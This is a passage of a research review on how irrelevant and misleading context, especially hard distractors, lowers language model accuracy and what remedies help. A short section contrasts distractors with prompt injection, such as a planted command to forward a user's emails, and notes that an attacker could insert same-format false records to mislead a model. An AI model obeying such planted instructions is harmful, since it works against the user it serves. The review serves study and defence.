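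In *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 89% of real search questions correctly when about 4,000 tokens of one repeated sentence surrounded the needed passage, and 87% with 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, accuracy was 82.5% when the filler was random Wikipedia passages and 62% when it was hard distractors. Each figure comes from 200 questions, so only the drop from 82.5% to 62% is clearly larger than chance would produce.

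*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models retrieved information less reliably from the middle of a long input than from its ends. Ghaffari and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small test with 40 questions and 20 documents. Gemma 3 4B answered 52.5% of the questions correctly when the needed document came first and 32.5–40% when it came later. With the needed document first, increasing the number of documents from 10 to 30 made almost no difference.

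### What makes a distractor hard

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how distracting a single passage is. They give a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to answer from the passage or else reply that the passage has no answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

$$DE = 1 - P(\text{no answer} \mid \text{question, passage})$$

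The researchers call an irrelevant passage a hard distractor if its distraction score is above 0.8 and a weak one if the score is below 0.2. Llama-3.3-70B answered 81.1% of questions correctly with the needed passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added, and 75.2% with a hard one added. Across the seven models in the study, adding one hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points.

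The measure isn't perfect, because a model may also fail to abstain when it learned the right answer in training, so Amiraz and colleagues use it only to rank passages for the same question.

One test question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again". The passage with the answer names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but only as a common misconception. Given both passages, the small model Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

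Hard distractors are common in practice because search systems supply them. Among the irrelevant passages a system retrieves for a model, those ranked near the top are more distracting than those further down, and better search systems return more distracting ones. A passage that looks relevant enough to be retrieved by mistake often misleads the model too. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that as distractors became more similar to the question, models reasoned at greater length and got fewer answers right. Making distractors longer didn't lengthen the reasoning, which suggests that the models were treating similar text as useful evidence.

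### Distractors and hidden instructions

A hidden instruction is a command placed in a document to make the model do someone else's task, such as forwarding the user's emails to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A distractor, such as the wrong date in the abandoned draft, contains no command. A model that relies on it is still answering the user's question, but answers it badly.

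Whether a text is a distractor or a hidden instruction depends on how it affects the model, not on its author's intentions. A dishonest landlord could plant a false draft among the emails, and it would still be a distractor, because it works by looking like evidence. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that an attacker might lower a model's accuracy this way, by inserting records with the same format as the right one but different answers. A model that never obeyed commands in documents would be safe from hidden instructions, but it could still give the date from the false draft.

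### The arithmetic of attention

Attention is one explanation of how a few hard distractors can greatly worsen a model's answers. The simplified account below treats each passage as a unit and considers a single attention step. Real models compute attention token by token, with many "heads" running in parallel in each of many layers.

Attention gives each passage a score for how well it matches what the model needs at that moment. A passage's weight is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all passages. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the scores of the unrelated passages to zero. If the needed passage scores g above each of n others, its weight is

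$$\frac{e^g}{e^g + n}$$

If the needed passage has a lead of g = 5, e^g is about 148. Among 100 other passages, its weight is 148/248, or 60%. Among 1,000, its weight is 148/1,148, or 13%. It matches the question equally well in both cases, but the small weights of the other passages add up. To restore its weight to 60%, g would have to rise to 7.3.

Now suppose that 10 of the 100 other passages are hard distractors that score only 1 below the needed passage. Each contributes e^4, or about 55, to the sum instead of 1. The needed passage's weight falls from 60% to 19%, and the ten hard distractors together get 70%.

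A higher score for the needed passage doesn't help much if the hard distractors' scores rise with it. If ten distractors stay 1 below the needed passage, its weight can't exceed 1/(1 + 10/e), or 21%, however large g becomes. So a model that got better at finding everything about leases, but no better at telling the signed lease from the draft, would be about as easily distracted as before.

Long inputs may also contain more near-misses by accident. Ghaffari and colleagues treat the scores of N distractors as random draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They prove that, to keep accuracy at a fixed level above chance, the score of the needed passage must grow roughly as

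$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The requirement grows slowly, from 3.0σ for 100 distractors to 3.7σ for 1,000. Real attention scores didn't follow a bell curve when the researchers checked, although the highest scores in Llama-3-8B came within 7% of the prediction. The near-misses don't always matter. Gemma 3 4B found a code in every trial with up to 400 unrelated sentences around it, or about 5,400 tokens.

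### A steep first decline

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of replacing more of the filler in a fixed-length input with hard distractors. These were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question, after GPT-4o-mini had removed any that contained the answer. The remaining filler was either the repeated sentence or random Wikipedia passages, and all the passages were in random order.

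The table compares the simplified model with Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at 128,000 tokens, with the repeated sentence as the other filler. The middle column uses the scores from the example above, with a total of 100 distractors.

| Share of distractors that are hard | Weight of needed passage (simplified model) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 87.0% |
| 1% | 49% | 85.5% |
| 2% | 42% | 82.0% |
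| 5% | 29% | 76.0% |
| 10% | 19% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 70.5% |
| 40% | 6% | 66.0% |
| 100% | 3% | 62.0% |

Both columns fall steeply at first and then level off. The first tenth of the hard distractors causes 58% of the total loss of accuracy, compared with 10% if every hard distractor did equal damage. On the three other question sets, the first tenth causes between two thirds and all of the same model's loss. The simplified model predicts this shape because the first few hard distractors have mostly weak competitors. Later ones compete with many others that are just as strong, and the needed passage has little weight left to lose.

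The paper also reports that attention on the needed document drops by 76% when 10 of 100 distractors are hard. This figure appears in a diagram and also seems to be a worked example. If the needed document scores 9, hard distractors 8 and easy ones 1, as in the diagram, the formula gives a fall from 97% to 21%, or about 76 percentage points. The 76% therefore repeats the same arithmetic with different numbers and isn't separate evidence for it.

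The main evidence on how this happens comes from measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues chose the attention heads that gave the needed passage the highest scores on 50 questions, then measured those heads on 150 others. The needed passage scored about 7 to 10 above the easy filler but only about 2 to 3 above the hard distractors. As a result, a token in a hard distractor got on average about 340 times the attention weight of a token in the easy filler.

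This supports the assumption behind the arithmetic, but it doesn't prove that lost attention caused the wrong answers. With 1,000 passages and margins of 8.5 and 2.5, around the middle of the measured ranges, the formula gives a fall in attention to the relevant passage from 83% to 11% when a tenth of the distractors are hard. Accuracy fell much less, from 87% to 72.5%, perhaps because the model needs little attention to find an answer or already knows some answers.

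The researchers also tried to change attention directly. They divided all the scores by 0.9, which widens the gaps between them and should favor the needed passage if it already has the highest score. In the simplified example, the passage's weight would rise from 19% to 22%. But accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. The researchers attribute the drop to the model never having worked with scores altered this way in training. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the one test that could have shown a causal link without evidence of one.

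### Similar text at a fixed length

Ghaffari and colleagues kept the input length fixed and varied how the distractors resembled the needed text. Each input had 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens, and one record answered a question about a fictional character, such as what Stannis Baratheon's castle is called. The table shows how many of the completed calls gave correct answers.

| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
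|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 51 of 51 | 60 of 60 |
| Other kinds of facts from the same fictional world | 36 of 36 | 60 of 60 |
| Same format, different characters | 32 of 36 | 58 of 60 |
| Same format, characters with the same surname | 32 of 32 | 59 of 60 |

The only statistically significant difference from the unrelated records was Claude's drop of 11.1 percentage points with same-format records (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 22.2), which comes from four wrong answers. About a third of the calls to Claude failed because of rate limits and timeouts, and those that succeeded may not have been typical. The researchers also tested Gemma 3 12B, but only 72 of its 1,840 calls succeeded.

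The inputs were equally long, so length can't explain Claude's drop. The shared format may not explain it either, because Claude made no errors when records in the same format were about characters with the same surname. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that Claude could still tell these characters apart by their first names, but first names also differed in the different-characters condition, where Claude did make errors. The difference between the two conditions may be luck. If Claude's four errors had fallen at random among its 68 answers in these conditions, all four would have landed in the different-characters condition about 7% of the time.

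*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) also gives some support for the effect of format, though it tested models that classify text rather than generate it. With 800 tokens of added text, one version got 76% right when that text was office boilerplate and 44% when it had a similar form to the text the model had to classify.

Another test by Ghaffari and colleagues probably shows what happens when a question has no clear answer, which is a different problem from distraction. Gemma 3 4B had to report a secret code from one sentence among 50 others. Its accuracy fell steeply, from 100% with no decoys to 67% with one, 33% with two and 7% with five, in 15 trials each. The decoys had exactly the same wording as the true sentence, apart from the number. As described, nothing in the text identified the right code, and a model that guessed would be right 50% of the time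 with one decoy, 33% with two and 17% with five.

These tests can show that the kind of text matters but not why, because none of them observed the model's attention while it chose between similar records.

### Interventions inside the model

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing cause, because they changed parts of models and observed the effect on the answers. They mostly studied text that is unrelated to the question and suggests no rival answer. In one example, they placed different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and had a model complete it. The table shows how each sentence changed the score of "Berlin" as the next word.

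| Text before the question | Change in score |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the score for "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement about Munich did. A fall of 2.3 makes "Berlin" ten times less likely relative to any word whose score stays the same. The model may still answer correctly if "Berlin" started far ahead.

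The researchers traced the effect in five open models, four with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and the older GPT-2 XL. The models' internal representation of "Germany" kept its usual associations after an irrelevant sentence. The interference appeared in a small number of attention heads, which the researchers call intrusion heads. These heads carried material from the irrelevant sentence to the point where the model predicts the answer, which made words like "computers" more likely but did little to suppress "Berlin" directly. "Berlin" lost support mainly because the same heads passed on less from the question.

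Competition for attention can explain only part of this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the intrusion heads moved about 9% of their attention to the irrelevant sentence. Nearly all of it came from a marker at the start of the input, and only about 1% from the words that identify the question's subject. The information the heads read from the question must therefore also have changed.

To test whether the heads caused errors, Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten of them in each model (roughly 1% of all heads) from reading the context. On four sets of arithmetic, general-knowledge and medical questions, this recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. What these heads read was therefore one cause of the errors, but not the only one.

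A second intervention recovered 97.6% but is less informative. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at the answer position with the state from a run without distractors. They did this near the final layer, where the state largely determines the next word, so near-complete recovery was to be expected wherever the damage started.

The account fits some models better than others. In Qwen2.5-7B, a short irrelevant sentence raised the score of the right answer by about 0.5 on average. Kukreja and colleagues didn't test adversarial inputs, so their results don't extend to hidden instructions.

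The biggest gap is that the experiments that traced the mechanism used at most 300 tokens of irrelevant text. The text's effect on the right answer stopped growing at about 50 tokens. A model can evidently be distracted this way without a long context, and the experiments can't show whether a model that used distant text better would be distracted more.

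## Whether stronger long-context models are distracted less

Researchers were measuring distraction before long inputs became common. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 grade-school mathematics problems. One problem gives facts about Jessica's and Claire's ages and asks how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father, which does not affect the answer.

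They produced 58,052 problems this way, many from each original, and tested Codex and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models of the time. Codex solved 95% of the original problems when the prompt included an example of step-by-step reasoning. But of the problems a model had solved with the basic prompts, at most 18% stayed solved no matter which kind of sentence the researchers added.

The 18% understates the models' ability, because getting any one version of a problem wrong counts as failure. If a problem had 40 versions and a model had an independent 95% chance of solving each, it would solve all 40 only 13% of the time. The models could evidently still do the mathematics, since at least one of 20 attempts reached the right answer in up to 99.7% of cases.

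Irrelevant details still distract newer models. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two such details to school math problems in Bangla lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. In *DAGGER* (2026), which also uses Bangla problems, the accuracy of the small model Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Models trained to reason at length did better but still lost 14 to 20 points, and they used about five times as many tokens.

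Strong models are sometimes distracted much less in English tests. In *Lost in the Noise*, a misleading passage lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on competition mathematics from 87.7% to 83.2%, and the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 93% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 76% to 41.4% on the same problems. The competition has only 30 problems, so the small drops could be due to chance, but DeepSeek-R1's drop probably wasn't.

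Whether better use of long context makes distraction worse depends on which of the three meanings of "better" applies.

### What each meaning predicts

| Meaning of "better" | Prediction | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Larger window | A model makes more mistakes as people give it more material | One model, increasingly long or cluttered inputs |
| Greater sensitivity | The same irrelevant text changes more of the model's answers | Several models or training stages, the same added text |
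| Better selection | The same irrelevant text costs the model less accuracy | Several models or training stages, with and without the text |

A larger window lets people include more text, some of which will be noise, but it doesn't make a model worse at handling any particular input. Greater sensitivity to distant text could do harm even if nobody changed their inputs, since a method like coherence boosting strengthens the influence of all such text.

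A model could also become both more sensitive to its context and better at selecting the relevant parts. Its overall accuracy might then rise even as irrelevant text changed more of its individual answers.

### Larger windows and longer inputs

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* comes closest to testing length by itself. In one experiment, the facts a model needed came at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of blank space between them. At the full length, the accuracy of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, fell by at least 7% on every task. Llama's largest drop was 48%, on a task that only required adding three numbers from a list of 50, and Mistral's was 30%, on school mathematics.

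Closed models mostly lost less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming, 1 on general knowledge and none on the sums. At the same length, Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 points and gained 6.2 on school mathematics, though it lost 11 on programming with only 7,500 tokens. The published figures for Claude are hard to trust because they are identical for two unrelated tasks and show losses of 38.8 to 67.6 points on general knowledge, while no loss elsewhere in the table exceeds 11.

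The researchers also checked whether the models could still find the facts. When 30,000 tokens of essays replaced the blank space, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions word for word, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. So a model can pass a test of finding text in a long input and still use that text badly.

Blank space contains nothing that could mislead a model, so these losses aren't distraction in the ordinary sense. They would still affect anyone who filled a larger window, whatever they filled it with. However, all five models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the difference between the open and closed ones suggests that length affects better models less.

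In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept the input length fixed and varied how much of the text resembled the answer. Each input is a collection of invented biographies, about 1,250 of them in 128,000 tokens. Each biography gives facts such as a person's birthplace, hobby and university, and a typical question asks for one of these facts about one person.

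The researchers varied the density of distractors by changing how many of the other biographies contained the kind of fact the question was about. If the question is about a hobby, for example, a model can't take the wrong hobby from a biography that doesn't mention one.

In tests of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an open model with a million-token window, accuracy fell as the density of distractors rose. It fell more when the model had to work out an age difference than when it only had to look up a fact. The result covers only one small model and two tasks, but it shows that a very large window doesn't protect a model from distractors.

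The model did better when Yang and colleagues replaced the other biographies with unrelated essays, presumably because the biography it needed stood out. The difference was 7.9% when the model had to find one fact, and rose to 28.3% and then 88.9% on harder versions that required several facts at once. A model given a large window full of similar contracts or emails is therefore likely to do worse than many tests with unrelated filler suggest.

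People who switch to a better model can get worse answers than before if they also give it more text. On the memory test with eight very similar requests, Gemini 3.6 Flash beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro at both 128,000 and a million tokens, but its score at a million was well below the older model's at 128,000.

### Sensitivity and answers that change both ways

Irrelevant text can improve a model's answers as well as worsen them. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" were "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, the top completions included the correct answer, "Spanish". Text on an unrelated topic, or random tokens, slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in nearly all the models.

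If irrelevant text improves some answers and worsens others, average accuracy hides most of its effect. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. With irrelevant text added, it gets 4 of those 80 wrong but 4 of the other 20 right. It still answers 80 correctly, so distraction measured as lost accuracy is zero, although 8 answers have changed.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, use two measures that would catch this. Let Δ_i be the change in the probability that the model answers question i correctly. Instability is the average size of this change over N questions, regardless of its direction:

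$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

In the example, Δ_i is −1 for four questions, +1 for four and 0 for the rest, so instability is 8/100, or 8%. The other measure is the average loss on the 10% of questions where performance drops most. These ten questions include the four that the model now gets wrong and six that didn't change, so the loss is 4/10, or 40%, even though the average over all 100 questions is unchanged.

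In the main experiment, the researchers put 10,000 tokens of made-up words, built from random letters, in front of each question. The models answered with no reasoning or as little as possible. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question with the added text and 20 without. Because answers also vary by chance, they estimated how much variation to expect without any added text and subtracted it. The table shows results for six of the eight models on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

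| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in average | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1 is very close to the invented example. Its average didn't change, but its score fell by almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Across all four question sets, GPT-5.5's average changed by at most 0.9 points and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. The worst-affected questions also differed between models, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, so nobody could list the fragile questions in advance and check only those.

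The table doesn't show that more capable models are more sensitive. GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models that ran without reasoning, and Mistral Large 3, which had the lowest accuracy in the table, was the least stable. But GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-4.1 on this set, so progress wasn't steady.

Comparisons of a single model at different stages of training fit the worry better. Zhang and colleagues followed the open model OLMo-3-7B through its training and found that instability first appeared as the model got better at the questions. It rose again when the developers fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and to give answers people prefer.

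Two other open models showed a similar pattern. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 12B from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the loss on its worst tenth also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Part of that rise may be because a model with more correct answers has more of them to lose. That would explain little of the rise in Qwen3.5-9B's loss, from 13.7 to 21.3 points, because its accuracy hardly changed.

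These results show that training can make a model more sensitive to irrelevant text while it improves in other ways. They don't show that long-context training does this, because the increases that Zhang and colleagues describe came at stages other than the one that extended OLMo-3's context window.

Ten tokens of made-up words were enough to change some answers. As the added text grew from 10 to 10,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's loss on its worst tenth kept rising, while GPT-5.5's levelled off at about 100 tokens. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering removed most of its disadvantage, although its answers to some questions still got much worse. People who use such models with reasoning on should see fewer of these changes than the table shows.

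### Selection in stronger models

If models are getting better at selecting relevant text, distractors should lower a weak model's accuracy a lot and a strong model's very little. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested a weak model with 1.9 billion parameters. It got 49.2% of one set of search questions right when given only a passage with the answer. Adding one distractor of about 200 words after that passage lowered this to 44.7%, and adding four lowered it to 37.8%. The model did worst when the answer passage was between distractors.

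The seven models in *Lost in the Noise* only roughly fit the prediction that stronger models are distracted less. The benchmark combines eleven sets of tasks, including mathematics, questions about documents and the use of software tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average without distractors. It lost 9% when the input included a random document and 38% when it included a text that a model had written to mislead. The weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, lost 81% with the misleading texts. But gpt-oss-120b lost 30% with these texts and scored slightly higher than Gemini did with them.

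These percentages exaggerate the losses somewhat because they are based on the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to a model's lowest scores. By ordinary averages of the same results, the misleading texts lowered Gemini's score by 29%, from 80.2 to 57.0, and gpt-oss-120b's by 21%. These are still large losses for models that did so well on clean inputs. Tools such as search improved the models' results on clean inputs but made those on noisy inputs worse. The researchers think the decline was partly because a false lead from one step carried over into the next.

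*Distractor-Aware Truncation*, from August 2026, tested newer models by removing noise. Simply shortening the input to see whether the answers improve can also remove evidence, and then the test measures two opposite effects at once.

The study shows that shortening an input can go badly wrong. Its main test, BABILong, hides simple facts about where people went and what they carried among passages from old books, in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The study cut each input to a quarter of its length, once by removing the middle, whatever it contained, and once by removing only text around the facts, so that all the facts remained. The table gives the percentage of right answers, with each result based on 240 questions.

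| Model | Full input | Middle removed | Only irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 6 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 16 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72 | 28 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93 | 31 | 95 |

Removing the middle left all the facts intact in fewer than 1% of the inputs. Every model did much worse, and the best ones declined the most because they had been making the best use of the facts. The strong models needed only a few sentences of the text, although these results alone might suggest that they needed all of it.

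Removing only the irrelevant text improved Haiku by 8 points and Sonnet by 10, but made no clear difference to Opus or GPT-5.5. This is the expected result if Opus and GPT-5.5 are better at selecting the relevant text, since a model that already ignores irrelevant text gains nothing from its removal.

According to the study, the results for Opus and GPT-5.5 were flat because both models were already at their ceiling. This is convincing for GPT-5.5, which scored 93%, but less so for Opus, which scored 72%. On questions that require two facts, Opus got 90% right with no irrelevant text and only 35–40% with 32,000 tokens in total. With three quarters of those tokens removed, it still got 35%. There were only 20 questions at each length, but the drop from 90% is too large to be luck.

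So even the quarter of the irrelevant text that remained was apparently enough to hurt Opus. An average that stays flat when most of the noise is removed doesn't prove that a model is immune to noise. The comparison between the two strongest models also isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.5 was allowed 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, while the Claude models had only 256 for their answers.

The results were less clear on other tasks. When models had to trace connections in a long list, removing irrelevant connections made no significant difference for any of the four. On the memory test with very similar requests, removing the other parts of the conversation lowered Sonnet's score by 11 points, even though all the requests and their replies remained. The study suggests that Sonnet had been using the surrounding conversation to orient itself.

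GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both have successors, which are probably better at picking out the relevant text. The rapid progress of Google's Flash models on the same memory test suggests this. But the test only measures how well a model tells similar requests apart, which is one kind of selection. In a different task, a few scattered decoys were enough to stop Opus 4.6 from finding an alphabetical run among random strings.

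### The effect of long-context training

Most of these studies compare models that differ in many ways besides their use of long context. Yang and colleagues came closer to isolating that factor by testing Qwen2.5-7B at several points as its developers extended its context from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Every test in this comparison used 32,000 tokens of biographies.

The model quickly got better at finding facts, and its accuracy peaked after about 4,000 training steps. Since every other biography was a potential distractor, this means it was picking out the right person more often. But its accuracy at reasoning about the facts it found stayed at around 10%.

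Two other abilities got worse as training went on: citing the biography that contained the answer, and declining to answer when the researchers had deleted the relevant fact. A model that answers anyway must either make something up or take the fact from someone else's biography, and Yang and colleagues don't report which happened.

If the model took facts from other people's biographies, it had become better at finding facts but also more easily misled by similar text, which would confirm both of Shah and colleagues' worries. This is the best evidence for their claim about distraction, but it comes from one fairly small model, tested before it was trained in how to respond to people. Yang and colleagues expect that training to help.

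### Which meaning the evidence supports

The evidence best supports the weakest version of the claim, that better models are distracted more because people give them longer and messier inputs. Models make more mistakes as inputs grow and as more of the text resembles the answer. Even recent models with million-token windows are far less reliable when those windows are full. But the inputs cause these mistakes, and a user can avoid many of them by including less text.

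Recent models tend to lose less performance than older or smaller ones when the same noise is added to their inputs, and most of the evidence is against the idea that models that are better at selecting relevant information are distracted more. There are enough exceptions, though, that a high score on clean inputs doesn't guarantee that a model will resist distraction.

It is still unclear whether models that use distant text better are also more sensitive to distracting passages. Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less stable, and long-context training made one model less likely to respond that an answer was missing, but no study has shown that better use of distant text was the cause. Shah and colleagues could test this with fairly little work, because they have a small model with meta-tokens and a comparable one without. They could give both models the same long inputs, with and without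 passages that resemble the answer. The meta-tokens would have to be spread evenly through the text so that they didn't mark the right passage.

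## Measures against distraction

Shah and colleagues propose only that users audit their pre-training data to stop models from writing profanities. (Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general text.) The researchers consider their own model safe from this problem because they trained it on C4, a collection of web text that was already filtered.

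An audit of the training data can find harmful or false text before a model learns from it, but it does little against distraction, which mostly comes from text that the model first sees when someone uses it. If an office pastes in two years of email that includes an abandoned draft of the lease, no audit could have removed that draft. An audit does just as little against phishing, because even a model that learned to write business emails from clean text can write a fake one for a user who wants it.

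### Keeping distractors out of the context

The most direct remedy for distraction is to remove the misleading passages. This works less well than one would expect, because a few hard distractors do most of the damage. In the simplified account of attention, the needed passage contributes 148 to the total, each unrelated passage contributes 1 and each hard distractor about 55. With 90 unrelated passages and h hard distractors, the needed passage's weight is

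$$\frac{148}{148 + 90 + 55h}$$

Suppose there are ten hard distractors and a filter removes some of them.

| Hard distractors left | Weight of needed passage | Share of lost weight recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0% |
| 5 | 29% | 23% |
| 1 | 51% | 73% |
| 0 | 62% | 100% |

A filter that removes half of the hard distractors recovers less than a quarter of the lost weight. In Gao and colleagues' measurements of Llama-3.1-8B, halving the share of hard distractors from a tenth to a twentieth similarly recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

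Gao and colleagues also tested filtering more directly, on two small models. One filter started with an input of 131,000 tokens in which 80% of the distractors were hard, and gradually removed the hard ones. The other started with 20% hard distractors and removed only random Wikipedia passages. As the input shrank to 47,000 tokens, the two filters improved accuracy about equally. The first filter improved it more only at 27,000 tokens, when 3% of the remaining distractors were hard.

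Most of the benefit therefore came from shortening the input, regardless of which passages were removed. This suggests that even a crude filter could help, but the experiment always kept the needed passage, which a real filter might delete.

Gao and colleagues recommend keeping hard distractors out of the context by having search systems return fewer, more relevant passages. A stricter search will sometimes miss the needed passage, however. It's also unclear how to make a search stricter in the right way, since Amiraz and colleagues found that better search systems return more distracting passages. Gao and colleagues say they haven't yet found an effective remedy.

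Having a model tidy up the context didn't help much either. *Lost in the Noise* tested three such methods, which refine the prompt over several rounds or keep organised notes. The methods removed only part of the noise and sometimes threw away information the task needed. The models doing the tidying were also vulnerable to the noise.

### Training with irrelevant context

Developers can instead teach a model to ignore irrelevant material by including such material in its training inputs. The clearest result comes from *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), a technical report by the Russian search company Yandex on a model it trained from scratch.

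Yandex added artificial long documents to the training data, along with questions that the documents answered. This raised the model's scores on standard long-context tests, but it also taught the model to rely too heavily on the documents it was given. When the developers added documents that didn't contain the answer to factual questions, scores fell by 30–40% compared with the same questions alone. They then trained the model on questions with irrelevant documents, which reduced the drop to 10%.

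The test was fairly harsh because each prompt began with four example questions whose documents contained the answers, which would encourage any model to look for the fifth answer in the documents too. But a model could answer the questions from memory, so the test doesn't show how well it can distinguish a signed lease from a draft. A model could also pass by ignoring documents in general. The finished model probably didn't do this, since it did well on tests that require reading up to 128,000 tokens.

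The training that improved the model's long-context scores came with a strong tendency to be misled by irrelevant documents, much as Shah and colleagues feared. However, Yandex doesn't report how distractible the model was before it was trained on long documents, so it is unclear how much of the problem that training caused. The documents could have this effect without containing anything harmful or false, so an audit for bad text would have missed it. An audit could have caught it by checking whether the training data included any unhelpful documents.

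*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a systematic way to build training data that counters distraction. Each example appears in several versions, with one to three irrelevant instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data, while the correct output stays the same. A model that follows an instruction because of its position or commanding tone will get some versions wrong, and training corrects it.

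But training on noisy examples can backfire. *Lost in the Noise* compared several remedies on the same models. The table gives the models' average scores when the input included a text written to mislead them.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 41.6 |
| Special prompt | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| Imitating good answers to noisy inputs | 16.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for a correct final answer | 31.5 | 42.3 |
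| Same, plus reward for finding the useful passage | 33.4 | 44.4 |

Imitation made both models much worse, apparently because they lost abilities they already had. Yandex's result may have been different because its noisy examples were a small part of a very large training run, while these models were fine-tuned only on the noisy data set.

Rewards worked better. They worked best when the model had to copy or paraphrase the useful information between two markers before answering, and another model checked it against a reference. This reward addresses the problem that a model graded only on its final answers can be right by luck or from memory and learn nothing about ignoring noise. However, someone must supply the reference passage for every training example. The larger model also gained only about three points, so the method may offer less to models that are already strong.

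### Restating the evidence

Anyone can ask a model to restate the evidence before it answers, and this requires no training. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* tested a two-step version. The model first recites the relevant passages from the long input, then answers from a short new prompt that contains only those passages and the question.

This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input. A small part of the gain may be unrelated to length, since accuracy without the essays also rose, from 70.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4o gained less. Its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4% on the harder of two sets of questions about documents at 32,000 tokens, and didn't change on the easier set at 128,000 tokens.

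The method requires an extra call to the model, and it fails when the model recites the wrong passage, because the second step uses only that passage. The researchers left out the results of open models on the document questions because these models failed to find the evidence and so did worse with the method than when answering directly. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) uses a similar final step for agents that search for evidence over several rounds. The final call receives the question and the collected evidence but none of the agent's earlier reasoning. This keeps an early misreading out of the answer, but the call can't recover evidence that the agent never found.

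Restating can also waste tokens if a model does it indiscriminately. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *REFACT*, trained models to restate a fact only when a step of their reasoning needed it, and in as few words as needed. They rewarded a model when another model could answer the question from the restated facts alone. The table shows average results for Qwen3-4B on five sets of questions about long documents. CARE is an earlier method that also trains models to restate facts.

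| Method | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.0 | 969 |
| CARE | 52.3 | 1,641 |
| REFACT | 55.3 | 401 |

CARE used about 70% more tokens than the untrained model and scored slightly lower, while REFACT used less than half as many and scored slightly higher. REFACT's reduction in tokens is more impressive than its 2.3-point gain, though REFACT requires training the model first.

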